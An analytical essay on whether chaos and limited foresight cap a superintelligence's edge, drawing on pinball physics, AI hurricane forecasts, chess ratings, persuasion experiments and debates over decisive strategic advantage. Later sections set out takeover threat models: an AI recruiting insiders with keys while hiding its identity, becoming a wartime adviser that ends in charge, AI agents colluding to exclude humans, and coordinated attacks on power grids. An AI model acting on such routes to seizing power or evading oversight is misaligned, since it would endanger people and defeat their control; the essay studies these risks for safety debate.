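An atom is about 10^-10 metres across. Since 5^12 is about 244 million, an error the size of an atom grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. This is larger than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit the next disk in the centre while the other missed it. Two more bounces would make the error about as wide as a pinball table.

Better measurement helps very little.

| Initial error | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
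|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | 11.9 |

Each of the first two steps down the table makes the measurement a thousand times more precise but adds only about 4.3 bounces, because 5 to the power of 4.3 is about a thousand. More computing power doesn't help once the calculation is exact, because the missing information is about where the ball started.

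Heninger cites Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to argue that nobody could position the ball more precisely than the width of an atom, even in principle, which seems too strong. The principle limits how precisely position and momentum can both be fixed, and for an 80-gram steel ball it would allow a position error roughly ten million times smaller than an atom. The atoms of the ball and the disks vibrate with heat, which would probably make this precision unachievable. But the correction hardly matters, because ten million times more precision would add only ten bounces.

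Predicting a few extra bounces could still be valuable in a contest. If people can measure the ball to within a micrometre and a machine can measure it to within an atom, the machine can predict the seventh to the eleventh bounces, which people can't. Someone betting on the ninth bounce would much rather have the machine's forecast, even though the machine can't predict the twentieth any better than people can.

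### Does a limit on foresight limit skill?

Heninger and Johnson use chaos to argue that superintelligence is not omniscience. They say intelligence brings diminishing returns in a chaotic system because an agent can't plan well around events it can't predict. They don't claim that intelligence becomes useless. It may be possible to predict a chaotic system's statistics, such as how often it rains in April, even when nobody can predict whether it will rain on a particular day. But some systems are harder to predict, because their statistics also change unpredictably or because they can settle into any of several patterns depending on how they start.

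Their most important example is the human brain. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by the same two authors, reports that chaos among neurons typically amplifies errors in less than a second. So where a brain behaves chaotically, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second. This makes manipulating people by simulating their brains look much less promising, because a machine couldn't try a thousand sentences on the simulation and rely on the real person to respond to the best one in the same way.

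The page also mocks a story in which an AI, locked in a box, says something that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice, starting a chain of events that ends in human extinction. Chaos would defeat a plan like that at several points. But the page says that the story comes from conversation and that its authors haven't found it in writing, so nobody may seriously defend it.

Persuasion doesn't usually depend on such exact forecasts. A con artist doesn't know what the next victim will say, but knows which stories tend to work and how to adapt them mid-conversation. Heninger and Johnson accept that rules of thumb like these can predict behaviour, perhaps better than any simulation could. They think it plausible that even a superintelligence couldn't manipulate people much better than humans can, but note that they hadn't yet looked at how well the most effective human brainwashing works.

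A common objection to arguments from chaos is that if planning requires prediction, and much of the world is too chaotic to predict, then humans shouldn't be able to plan either. Yet people have built cities and travelled to the moon, presumably by finding the parts of the world that are regular enough to rely on. So chaos limits a superintelligence to roughly the human level only if humans have already found nearly all the useful regularities. Chaos theory doesn't show that they have, and it would be odd to believe so while also expecting human science to keep advancing.

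AI Impacts considers a more careful argument by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who suggest that intelligence matters more for short-term tasks, where detailed prediction is possible, than for long-term ones, where everyone has to rely on rules of thumb. Their evidence is from Sweden, where doctors, lawyers and economists score higher on cognitive tests than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that people helped by narrow AI systems could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely. It points out that leaders may need other qualities, such as charisma, which could also explain the Swedish figures, and that intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos. The argument might show that a superintelligence's lead would be smaller than expected, but not that it would be close to zero.

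Some people are much better at pinball than others, which is a problem for the claim that chaos limits skill. Heninger explains that professionals avoid the chaotic parts of the table. They catch the ball on a flipper, hold it still, and then aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. Because they keep the ball away from the disks, they don't need to know how it would bounce between them.

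A scathing comment on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* argues that this concession defeats the article's argument. The calculation is about a ball that nobody touches, so it can't show how well anyone can play. Another reader quotes the writer Gwern, who says that professionals can go for days without losing a ball and are stopped mainly by fatigue. The commenter also lists ways to get a high score by cheating, such as steering the ball with magnets or opening the machine and reprogramming it.

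These criticisms seem right about skill. Heninger's calculation refutes the claim that a superintelligence could predict any event, and the refutation doesn't depend on an opponent who reacts to the prediction. But the calculation doesn't show that a superintelligence would be bad at pinball. AI Impacts comes close to accepting this when it says that engineers can sometimes remove the chaos from a system or make it irrelevant, so not everything chaotic is beyond prediction and control.

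### What AI has done for hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasting is a good test of how much foresight AI can add, because the weather is chaotic and forecasters keep careful records of their mistakes. Heninger and Johnson put the limit for detailed weather forecasts at about ten days, after which historical averages do better. Other estimates are nearer two weeks.

Hurricane forecasts had improved a great deal before AI arrived. According to Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, the US National Hurricane Center has cut its errors in predicting the paths of Atlantic storms one to three days ahead by about 75% over the past couple of decades. Errors still grow quickly as forecasts reach further ahead. In 2025 the centre's forecasts missed an Atlantic storm's position by an average of 37 km at 12 hours and 300 km at five days.

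The centre first used AI models in its regular work that year. One model, from Google DeepMind, was slightly more accurate than the official forecasts of Atlantic storms' paths from 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific it was more accurate from two to five days ahead, although the official forecasts there were the most accurate on record at most of those ranges. The official forecasters could see the model's predictions, along with those of many other models, when they made their own.

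The model was less useful for forecasting storms' strength. Cangialosi and colleagues found that it was about as accurate as the official Atlantic forecasts at most lead times and less accurate at two. The season was difficult, with three storms reaching the top category and 23 episodes of very rapid strengthening. Official forecasts of strength made two and a half to five days ahead had errors 40–50% above the recent average.

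The official forecast made four days before Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025 was off by only about 20 km. Slides from NOAA, the US weather agency, describe DeepMind's forecasts of the storm's path as comparable to the official ones or slightly better, and much better than those of every other individual model.

In August 2026 the company published a fuller test in *Nature*, using storms from 2023 and 2024. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts were, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. At the rate of the previous twenty years, that improvement would have taken about a decade. The model produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute, and now generates 1,000 possible futures for each storm, up from 50 in 2025. Generating more futures makes it more likely that some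 will include a rare but dangerous event, such as a sudden increase in strength.

The lead has since grown. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that up to 6 September 2026 the model's five-day forecasts of storms' paths were as much as 30% more accurate than the official ones. Its forecasts of storms' strength were as accurate as the official ones, and a method that combines several models did better than both. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, describes how conventional models in October at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards south-eastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would head for the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore.

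Other tests also favour AI, with some caveats. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compared forecasts covering 178 tropical cyclones and found that the two AI models in operational use beat a leading conventional system by a wider margin near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. *WeatherNext 3* (2026), on DeepMind's next model, reports consistent but relatively small further gains in predicting cyclones' path and strength. The possible futures the new model generates also tend to be too similar, so it underestimates its uncertainty. This could harm an agent that risked everything on a forecast.

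These results support both sides of the argument about chaos. A very large improvement in method gave forecasters about one extra day, and nobody has produced a reliable forecast of a hurricane's path a month ahead. But the model works with data about 100 times coarser than traditional high-resolution models use, and Google DeepMind says that researchers don't yet fully understand why this is enough. So human forecasters had been well short of what was possible with the information they already had. The extra day also makes a large difference to someone deciding whether to evacuate a city.

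### The expert and the novice

Chess players rarely know what their opponents will do next, but strong players still beat weak ones. The philosopher William James used this fact in his 1884 lecture "The Dilemma of Determinism", where he imagined an expert playing to beat a novice. The expert can't foresee the novice's actual moves, but knows all the possible ones and how to answer each in a way that leads towards victory. The game may take a winding course, but checkmate "infallibly arrives".

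James was writing about providence, the idea that God guides the world towards a chosen end. Many people thought this required God to know or settle every human choice in advance, which seems to leave no room for free will. In James's comparison, the novice stands for human beings and the expert for God. God could leave some choices open, wait to see what people did, and still be certain of the final result.

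Peter Geach took up the idea in *Providence and Evil* (1977), which compares God to a grandmaster who can announce a plan beforehand and still carry it out, because no move by the other players could force a change. Open theists, including Gregory Boyd, believe that God doesn't know for certain what people will freely choose. They have used the chess master too, because the comparison separates control over an outcome from knowledge of the steps that lead to it. But it guarantees only the outcome, and the expert may lose several pieces on the way, which is serious if the pieces represent people.

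Writers on AI usually make the comparison from the point of view of someone who plays worse than the expert. In "Belief in Intelligence" (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky couldn't predict either player's moves, but he could predict that Kasparov would win. The earlier example of a person playing against Stockfish makes the same point. In a sufficiently uneven game, both players can foresee the result even though neither can foresee the moves.

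James's expert has advantages that a real one lacks. No human or machine knows a provably winning reply to every move in chess. A grandmaster only knows replies that are good enough against a weak player, who will make more mistakes later. These replies wouldn't be enough against an equal. The expert also knows the rules, sees the whole board and gets a turn after each of the novice's moves. If the novice could hide pieces or make ten moves in a row, the expert might need to foresee much more.

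### Feedback instead of foresight

An agent that can't see far ahead can act, observe the result, correct its course, and repeat. Engineers call this feedback. A driver uses it to stay in a lane without predicting every gust of wind.

Feedback can control a chaotic system by correcting errors before they have time to grow. Suppose a player could nudge the ball on Heninger's table, leaving an error of 1 mm after each nudge. Without further nudges, the error would grow to 5 mm after one bounce, 25 mm after two and 125 mm after three. But a player who nudged the ball after every bounce would never face an error of more than 5 mm. The player could keep the ball bouncing between the disks forever, even though no one could predict where it would be if it went a dozen bounces without nudges.

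The long comment on the pinball post gives several real examples. The hot gas in a fusion reactor is so unstable that it would escape within milliseconds, but fast control systems that aren't especially intelligent hold it in place. A pendulum can balance upside down if its pivot vibrates quickly enough. The commenter argues that speed, foresight and force can substitute for one another, so a slow controller needs better predictions or harder pushes than a fast one.

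Chaos can even reduce the effort needed to control a system. If a tiny change in a ball's path makes a large difference three bounces later, a tiny nudge at the right moment can send the ball almost anywhere. But the agent has to keep nudging, because it soon loses control of a chaotic system if it loses contact with it. For example, AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds, but anyone who tried to steer it would have to adjust the plan daily.

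Fast feedback also gets round randomising, a defence that works against prediction. If an opponent picks rock, paper or scissors at random, any predictor will win only as often as it loses, on average. But the commenter mentions a robot that watches the human's hand with a high-speed camera and forms the winning shape in response, which works even if the human chooses at random. Randomising protects a choice only until the opponent can see it, so it works less well against a machine that can react before the choice takes effect.

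### Where feedback fails

An agent can use feedback to correct a mistake only if it gets another try. Some of the most important moves in a conflict may not allow one. A failed surprise attack, for example, would warn the victim. A careful agent could rehearse, begin with steps that look harmless, or choose a plan that it can abandon halfway. But if the plan includes even one step that it can't take back, it has to predict the result of that step, and chaos may prevent this.

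Long delays are a subtler problem. Suppose a shower is running 10 degrees too cold, and each turn of the tap takes a minute and a half to affect the water. Once a minute, the bather adjusts the tap by the full amount the water seems to be off. After the first turn the setting is perfect, but the water is still cold a minute later, so the bather turns it up another 10 degrees. The water eventually gets 10 degrees too hot, the bather overcorrects in the other direction, and the temperature swings back and forth forever. A more intelligent bather would know about the delay and wait, but that requires predicting what the water will do.

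Delay does even more harm in a chaotic system. If the pinball player has to wait two bounces between nudges, a 1 mm error grows to 25 mm, which is enough to miss a disk. With a delay of six bounces, each nudge would have to leave an error of no more than about 1.3 thousandths of a millimetre. A superintelligence could face such delays even if it calculated its corrections instantly, because it would still have to wait for the evidence.

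Luck can also decide a contest, especially a short one. Suppose the better player has a 55% chance of winning each round, and neither side can change those odds.

| Rounds played | Better player's chance of winning most of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 101 | about 84% |
| 1,001 | more than 99.9% |

The weaker side has a 45% chance of winning a single round but almost no chance of coming out ahead over a thousand. A superintelligence with a small advantage would therefore benefit from dividing a struggle into many small contests, none of which could ruin it, while its opponents would be better off staking everything on one. More rounds wouldn't help the superintelligence in a lottery, where skill makes no difference.

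In some games there is nothing to gain from being cleverer. AI Impacts compares three games. In chess, the best machines are far better than the best people. In pinball, nobody can plan more than a few bounces ahead, so a machine would have to win through faster reactions or by keeping the ball out of the chaotic areas. Noughts and crosses has only a few thousand possible positions, and most people learn as children how to force a draw. A player who always completes a line when possible, blocks the opponent's lines and watches for double threats can't lose, so a superintelligence would draw every game against a careful ten-year-old.

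A large enough head start can have the same effect in a game that does reward intelligence. One reader of the pinball post points out that even a perfect Go player would lose to an average player who started with enough extra stones. Another replies that people are giving AI systems as many such advantages as they can.

The ten-year-old can count on a draw only while both players keep to the rules. A superintelligence that had to win could distract the child, offer a bribe, or propose a game of chess instead. Humans relying on a game they couldn't lose would have to make sure the machine couldn't choose a different one.

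## How large an edge would be decisive, and what else would it take?

If the theorems allow a machine to know far more than humanity about what matters in a contest, they don't rule out a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination. But this reply to the objection doesn't show that a superintelligence would have one. Similarly, a proof that no law of mathematics or physics stops a thief from opening a certain safe doesn't show that the thief will open it. The thief still has to get into the building and finish before the guard comes round.

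The lack of proof also does not show that the danger is small. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reviews the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would kill everyone. He objects that "intelligence is not the same as power", but he also thinks it is too early for sceptics to declare victory. Evidence of how far a fallible machine can surpass people would help to settle the matter, as would an account of what the machine would need besides skill.

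### Chess

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

*The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (Understanding AI, May 2023), put the strongest chess engine's rating at about 3,500 and the best humans' at around 2,800. A gap of 700 points gives the engine an expected score of 0.983 per game. Over a hundred games, the human could expect fewer than two points, perhaps from three or four draws. This estimate is rough because engines earn their ratings mostly by playing one another.

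Ratings predict results when both sides start equal, which they wouldn't in a struggle between a new AI and the rest of the world. Games in which the weaker player gets a head start are a better guide to how large a disadvantage skill can overcome. In January 2016 the engine Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, and gave him an advantage in each, such as an extra pawn or several free moves. Nakamura drew three games and lost the fourth. So a fairly small head start cancelled most of a very large advantage in skill. Engines have improved since then, but a grandmaster would still beat any engine that started with only a king and pawns.

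Access to a weaker machine may help people less. A comment on Katja Grace's reading-group post describes a match in which the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, using an older engine rated about 3,050, lost 3.5–0.5 to Stockfish, then rated 3,290. By the rating formula, the older engine's expected score on its own was about 0.8 points from four games. Four games are far too few to show that Naroditsky lowered the engine's score, but they give no sign that his judgement made up for the weaker engine.

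### Persuasion

Chess has fixed rules, but a contest for power would depend much more on getting people to cooperate. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI persuades people, using four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the main design, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

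The elite human debaters, who included four world champions, competed under favourable conditions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them |
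|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and accurate claims worked no better than inaccurate ones. Nobody could force a hostile AI to write slowly, so the advantage is real. But the experiments give little support to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine could write something nobody can resist.

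The AI also raised more money than canvassers from a firm that used to fundraise for Save the Children. People could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus, and talking with the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking with the canvassers.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues also detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

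AI may be less persuasive outside studies, where people don't have to listen to it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks, this shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while one openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21. They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to have such a conversation. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) similarly finds no evidence that AI's success in studies has carried over to the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, thinks that real influence may be harder to achieve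 than the studies suggest.

These findings are reassuring about mass opinion, but an AI seeking power might need only a few people with the right passwords or keys. If each person it approached had a 5% chance of agreeing to help, and it could approach a hundred people without consequences, it would almost certainly recruit at least one. But if each person also had a 20% chance of reporting it, the chance of recruiting someone before the first report would be only 5/25, or 20%. Its prospects would then depend more on hiding its identity than on being persuasive.

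### Forecasting world events

Ordinary human forecasters also leave room for improvement, though the best people have already achieved some of it. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reviews a tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which volunteers estimated the chances of events such as a North Korean missile test. The tournament used the Brier score, which measures a forecast's squared error. On the scale Sotala uses, a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. After a year the best participants, known as superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. The superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away.

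AI has been slower to overtake people at forecasting than at chess. In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 on the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, which uses a scale half as large, and the best language model scored 0.101. The institute projected from the trend that models would catch up in about November 2026. That may not happen, and even matching the best people would leave models far short of the lead that engines have in chess.

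### Is there less room at long range?

This pattern fits Barak and Edelman's argument that intelligence matters less for long-term decisions, where everyone relies on rules of thumb. The fading effects of persuasion also fit that argument, as does Tetlock's earlier research, in which experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-range political forecasts. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom Sotala quotes, said the experts did poorly because large historical developments are too complex to forecast.

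Other evidence points the other way. The superforecasters' skill let them forecast about three times as far ahead. Google DeepMind's hurricane model had its largest reported lead over the official forecasts at five days, not at twelve hours. AI Impacts also argues, as a proposed correction to Barak and Edelman's account, that chaos reduces the benefit of each extra bit of intelligence, but that the best possible performance may still require a high level of skill because good rules of thumb are hard to find.

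Naroditsky's match is weak evidence against Barak and Edelman's conclusion that people helped by narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence, at least when the helper is clearly weaker than the opponent. If the helper is as strong as the opponent, people may do much better, but then their safety depends on whether they control the helper.

### Could machines be unable to get there at all?

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that no machine will ever reach even human-level general intelligence, which is a much stronger claim. They argue that computers run mathematical models, and that nobody can build an adequate model of a system as complex as a human being in a changing society. If they are right, there will never be a superintelligence to gain an advantage.

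Their main technical idea is that such systems are *non-ergodic*, which means the average over many possible histories may differ from the long-run average along any one of them. They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters, in which a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 0.9, so a typical player who keeps going loses about 5% a round.

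Machine learning has a related weakness. A system that does well on its training data is guaranteed to do well on new cases only if they come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith say this condition never holds for human intelligence and its surroundings.

But a strategy with no guarantee of success can still succeed. Even in Peters's game, a player who stakes only a quarter of their wealth each round multiplies it by 1.125 after a win and 0.9 after a loss, and so gains about 0.6% a round in the long run. Landgrebe and Smith warn that this game doesn't generalise to real complex systems. A machine wouldn't know the odds in a war, but neither would people. Landgrebe and Smith think that human brains can respond well to such situations without preparation, because intelligence depends on the workings of the whole organism, which nobody can model. But a machine doesn't necessarily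 have to copy the organism to beat it, just as the programmers of chess engines didn't need a model of Garry Kasparov's brain.

Landgrebe and Smith are more convincing about benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models. When OpenAI audited 138 problems from a popular programming test, it found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, and several leading models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith concede, however, that a faulty test doesn't show that the models lack the ability being tested.

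Leaked answers can't explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic's models produced in November 2026, because nobody had an earlier proof to leak. A new proof millions of lines long is also hard to reconcile with Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines will fail on sequences of words that aren't in their training material. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics, unlike ordinary life, has fixed rules. But they have also argued that machines can't cope with the shifting contexts and intentions of human dialogue, and AI has now beaten champion debaters in live conversations with strangers. Those conversations were too short to show that a machine could sustain a friendship or run a conspiracy.

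A partial model of a complex system may be enough to win, even if nobody can model the system completely. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models exist and count language models among them. A weather model is also partial, but it can still be better than competing models.

### Sotala's case for a large gap

Sotala accepts that prediction has real limits but sees no reason to think people are close to them. The size of the birth canal, the brain's energy needs and the speed of nerve signals all restrict human intelligence. It would be a coincidence if extra intelligence stopped being useful at just the level these constraints allow.

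According to Klein's research, people can usually handle only about three causes and six steps at once when they imagine how a situation might develop. In one of his examples, a professor predicted the course of Poland's economy after communism fairly well by considering inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. Less expert people considered only two of these and didn't work through how events would unfold. The professor's main mistake was to expect the government to close unproductive factories more ruthlessly than it did. A machine could include the government's willingness to close factories, and hundreds of other causes, in its model.

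The gains also continue among very able people. Sotala cites a long-running study in which 3.8% of the lowest quarter of the top 1% in ability had earned patents, compared with 7.5% of the highest quarter and 19% of a group selected as the top one in 10,000. The differences may partly reflect better schools and richer parents, and none of these people was superhuman, but the results don't suggest that the gains stop just above average human ability.

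Sotala expects a machine to learn faster than its opponents and react better as events unfold, rather than draw up a flawless plan for world conquest in advance. This makes a large advantage plausible, particularly in work where a machine can practise against recorded data. He also says a takeover within days or weeks remains plausible, but this claim is much less well supported, because his evidence is mostly about learning and includes little about factories, armies or rival machines.

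### From skill to control

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of building their conclusion into their definition of intelligence, the ability both to predict the world and to steer it. An economist can understand a market without being able to direct it. The review goes too far when it says that language models can't act in the world, since Genewein and colleagues mention one case in which AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. But being able to write programs doesn't give an AI control of an army or a power station.

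To gain a decisive advantage, a superintelligence would also need a lead over rivals with similar systems, physical resources, time for experiments, and opponents with weak defences. If each had an independent 50% chance, the chance of having all four would be about 6%. But they aren't independent, because a large lead would make the others more likely. If the lead still had a 50% chance but raised the chance of each of the other three to 80%, the chance of having all four would be about 26%. These numbers are invented, but they show that we can't judge how likely a decisive advantage is just from the number of conditions or from the machine's greater intelligence.

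### A lead over rivals

In Grace's reading group, one reader argued that a small project could gain a decisive advantage without outproducing the world, by concentrating on a few military targets or stealing resources. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries if it became 1,000 times as productive, and would account for only a modest share of world output if it became 10,000 times as productive. He also thought that governments would be more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than to let it seize theirs. The reader answered that an AI could also turn its opponents against one another.

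Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a fast and surprising change could be decisive. If AI research suddenly became far more valuable than everything else, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. He thought this was unlikely, and that better communication and decision-making could make it even less likely.

The value of a head start depends on how progress accelerates. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a six-month lead gives the leader about 3.2 times as much effective computing power as the follower, and this ratio stays the same as long as both grow equally fast. But if AI speeds up its own development, growth may become *hyperbolic*, meaning that the growth rate rises with the level already reached. The table gives a simple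 example in which the follower is always six months behind.

| Month | Leader's level | Follower's level | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.25 times |
| 12 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 times |
| 18 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2 times |
| 23 | 24.0 | 3.4 | 7 times |

The formula would give the leader an infinite level by month 24, which is impossible. Genewein and colleagues expect physical limits and other friction to slow growth well before then. The follower could then catch up, unless the leader had already used its advantage. So a short lead might be decisive during a brief period and worth little before or after it.

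Kraus points out that by the time a superintelligence exists, there may be billions of other capable AI agents, which could help people resist it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those agents to cooperate with one another and exclude humans, because nobody will know how to keep them on humanity's side. Kraus replies that even imperfect loyalty might be enough to prevent a conspiracy that large. Neither side has a real case to cite, because nobody has yet had to manage billions of such agents.

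### Physical resources

In Understanding AI, Lee makes the best case that intelligence without resources achieves little. Leo Szilard saw in 1939 how to make an atomic bomb, but building one took tens of thousands of people and billions of dollars, and President Truman, not Szilard, decided how to use it. A modern weapons expert sent back 100,000 years would probably starve or be killed by Neanderthals before making a gun. An AI that killed everyone would also lose the technicians who keep its data centres running, and in 2023 Lee thought robots were decades away from replacing them.

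The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru suggest how an intruder might get round this problem. The conquistadors had better weapons, but they also benefited from disease, captured their opponents' leaders and gained many local allies. Readers of Grace's post disagreed about how much the weapons mattered. One reader, Daniel Kokotajlo, argued that the allies make the example more relevant. An AI might start as the adviser to one side in a human war and end up in charge, so it wouldn't need its own army at first.

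Lee doubts that an AI could inspire lasting loyalty, because people trust friends and those they meet in person. But the AI adviser Kokotajlo describes wouldn't need anyone's affection. A government losing a war might follow the AI's advice because it worked. The need for physical resources is therefore a weaker barrier than Lee suggests, but still a real one, because allies can change their minds.

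### Time for experiments

Thinking faster doesn't make a chemical reaction or a drug trial run faster. Suppose a weapons project would take people ten years, eight spent thinking and two spent waiting for experiments. A machine that thought infinitely fast would still need two years, a fifth of the time people would take. To finish sooner, it would have to run fewer experiments, faster ones, or more of them at the same time.

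Kraus writes that Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to learn more from existing data, use simulations, choose designs that work despite remaining uncertainties, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. He accepts that these methods could save a lot of time, but doubts that they would make something like microscopic self-replicating factories easy to invent, especially for a machine that was only moderately superhuman.

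Sotala suggests that the machine could avoid the problem by starting with work that needs few experiments, such as mathematics, programming and computer security. It could also learn a great deal about people from videos, online discussions and published research. Sotala seems right about the order in which an AI would gain abilities, and recent progress in mathematics and programming fits that order. But if the AI's plan depended on a new weapon, it would eventually have to find out whether the weapon worked.

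### Weak defences

Lee advised keeping power stations, pipelines and weapons under human control and off the internet. He found the record of past cyberattacks reassuring. In 2015, for example, hackers cut off power to about 200,000 people in Ukraine, but workers restored it within hours by bypassing the computers. He thought even if AI made such attacks 100 times as common and 10 times as damaging, they would be a nuisance and not a threat to humanity's existence.

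His estimate assumes that AI would produce more attacks of the same general kind. An intelligent attacker might instead cut the power, sabotage the repairs and spread false orders at the same time. Disconnecting machines from the internet doesn't fully protect them either. The computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme reached machines with no internet connection, probably on a USB stick that somebody carried in. Lee's article lists that attack among the three most important of the previous 15 years.

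Kraus also suggests less drastic precautions. AI companies could protect their models better against theft, laboratories could check more carefully what they make and for whom, and cheap AI systems could watch more powerful ones for signs of plotting. He points out that in Yudkowsky and Soares's fictional takeover, the developers do no real safety testing and nobody suspects an AI of starting the plague. In 2014 Christiano also expected the world to prepare once human-level AI looked plausible.

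Better AI helps both attackers and defenders. Genewein and colleagues report that an AI found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, that could give an intruder greater control of a computer, and that it drafted the repairs. Defenders who run such a system first can remove many of an attacker's opportunities. But they have to install the repairs on every important machine, because an attacker may need only one that they missed.
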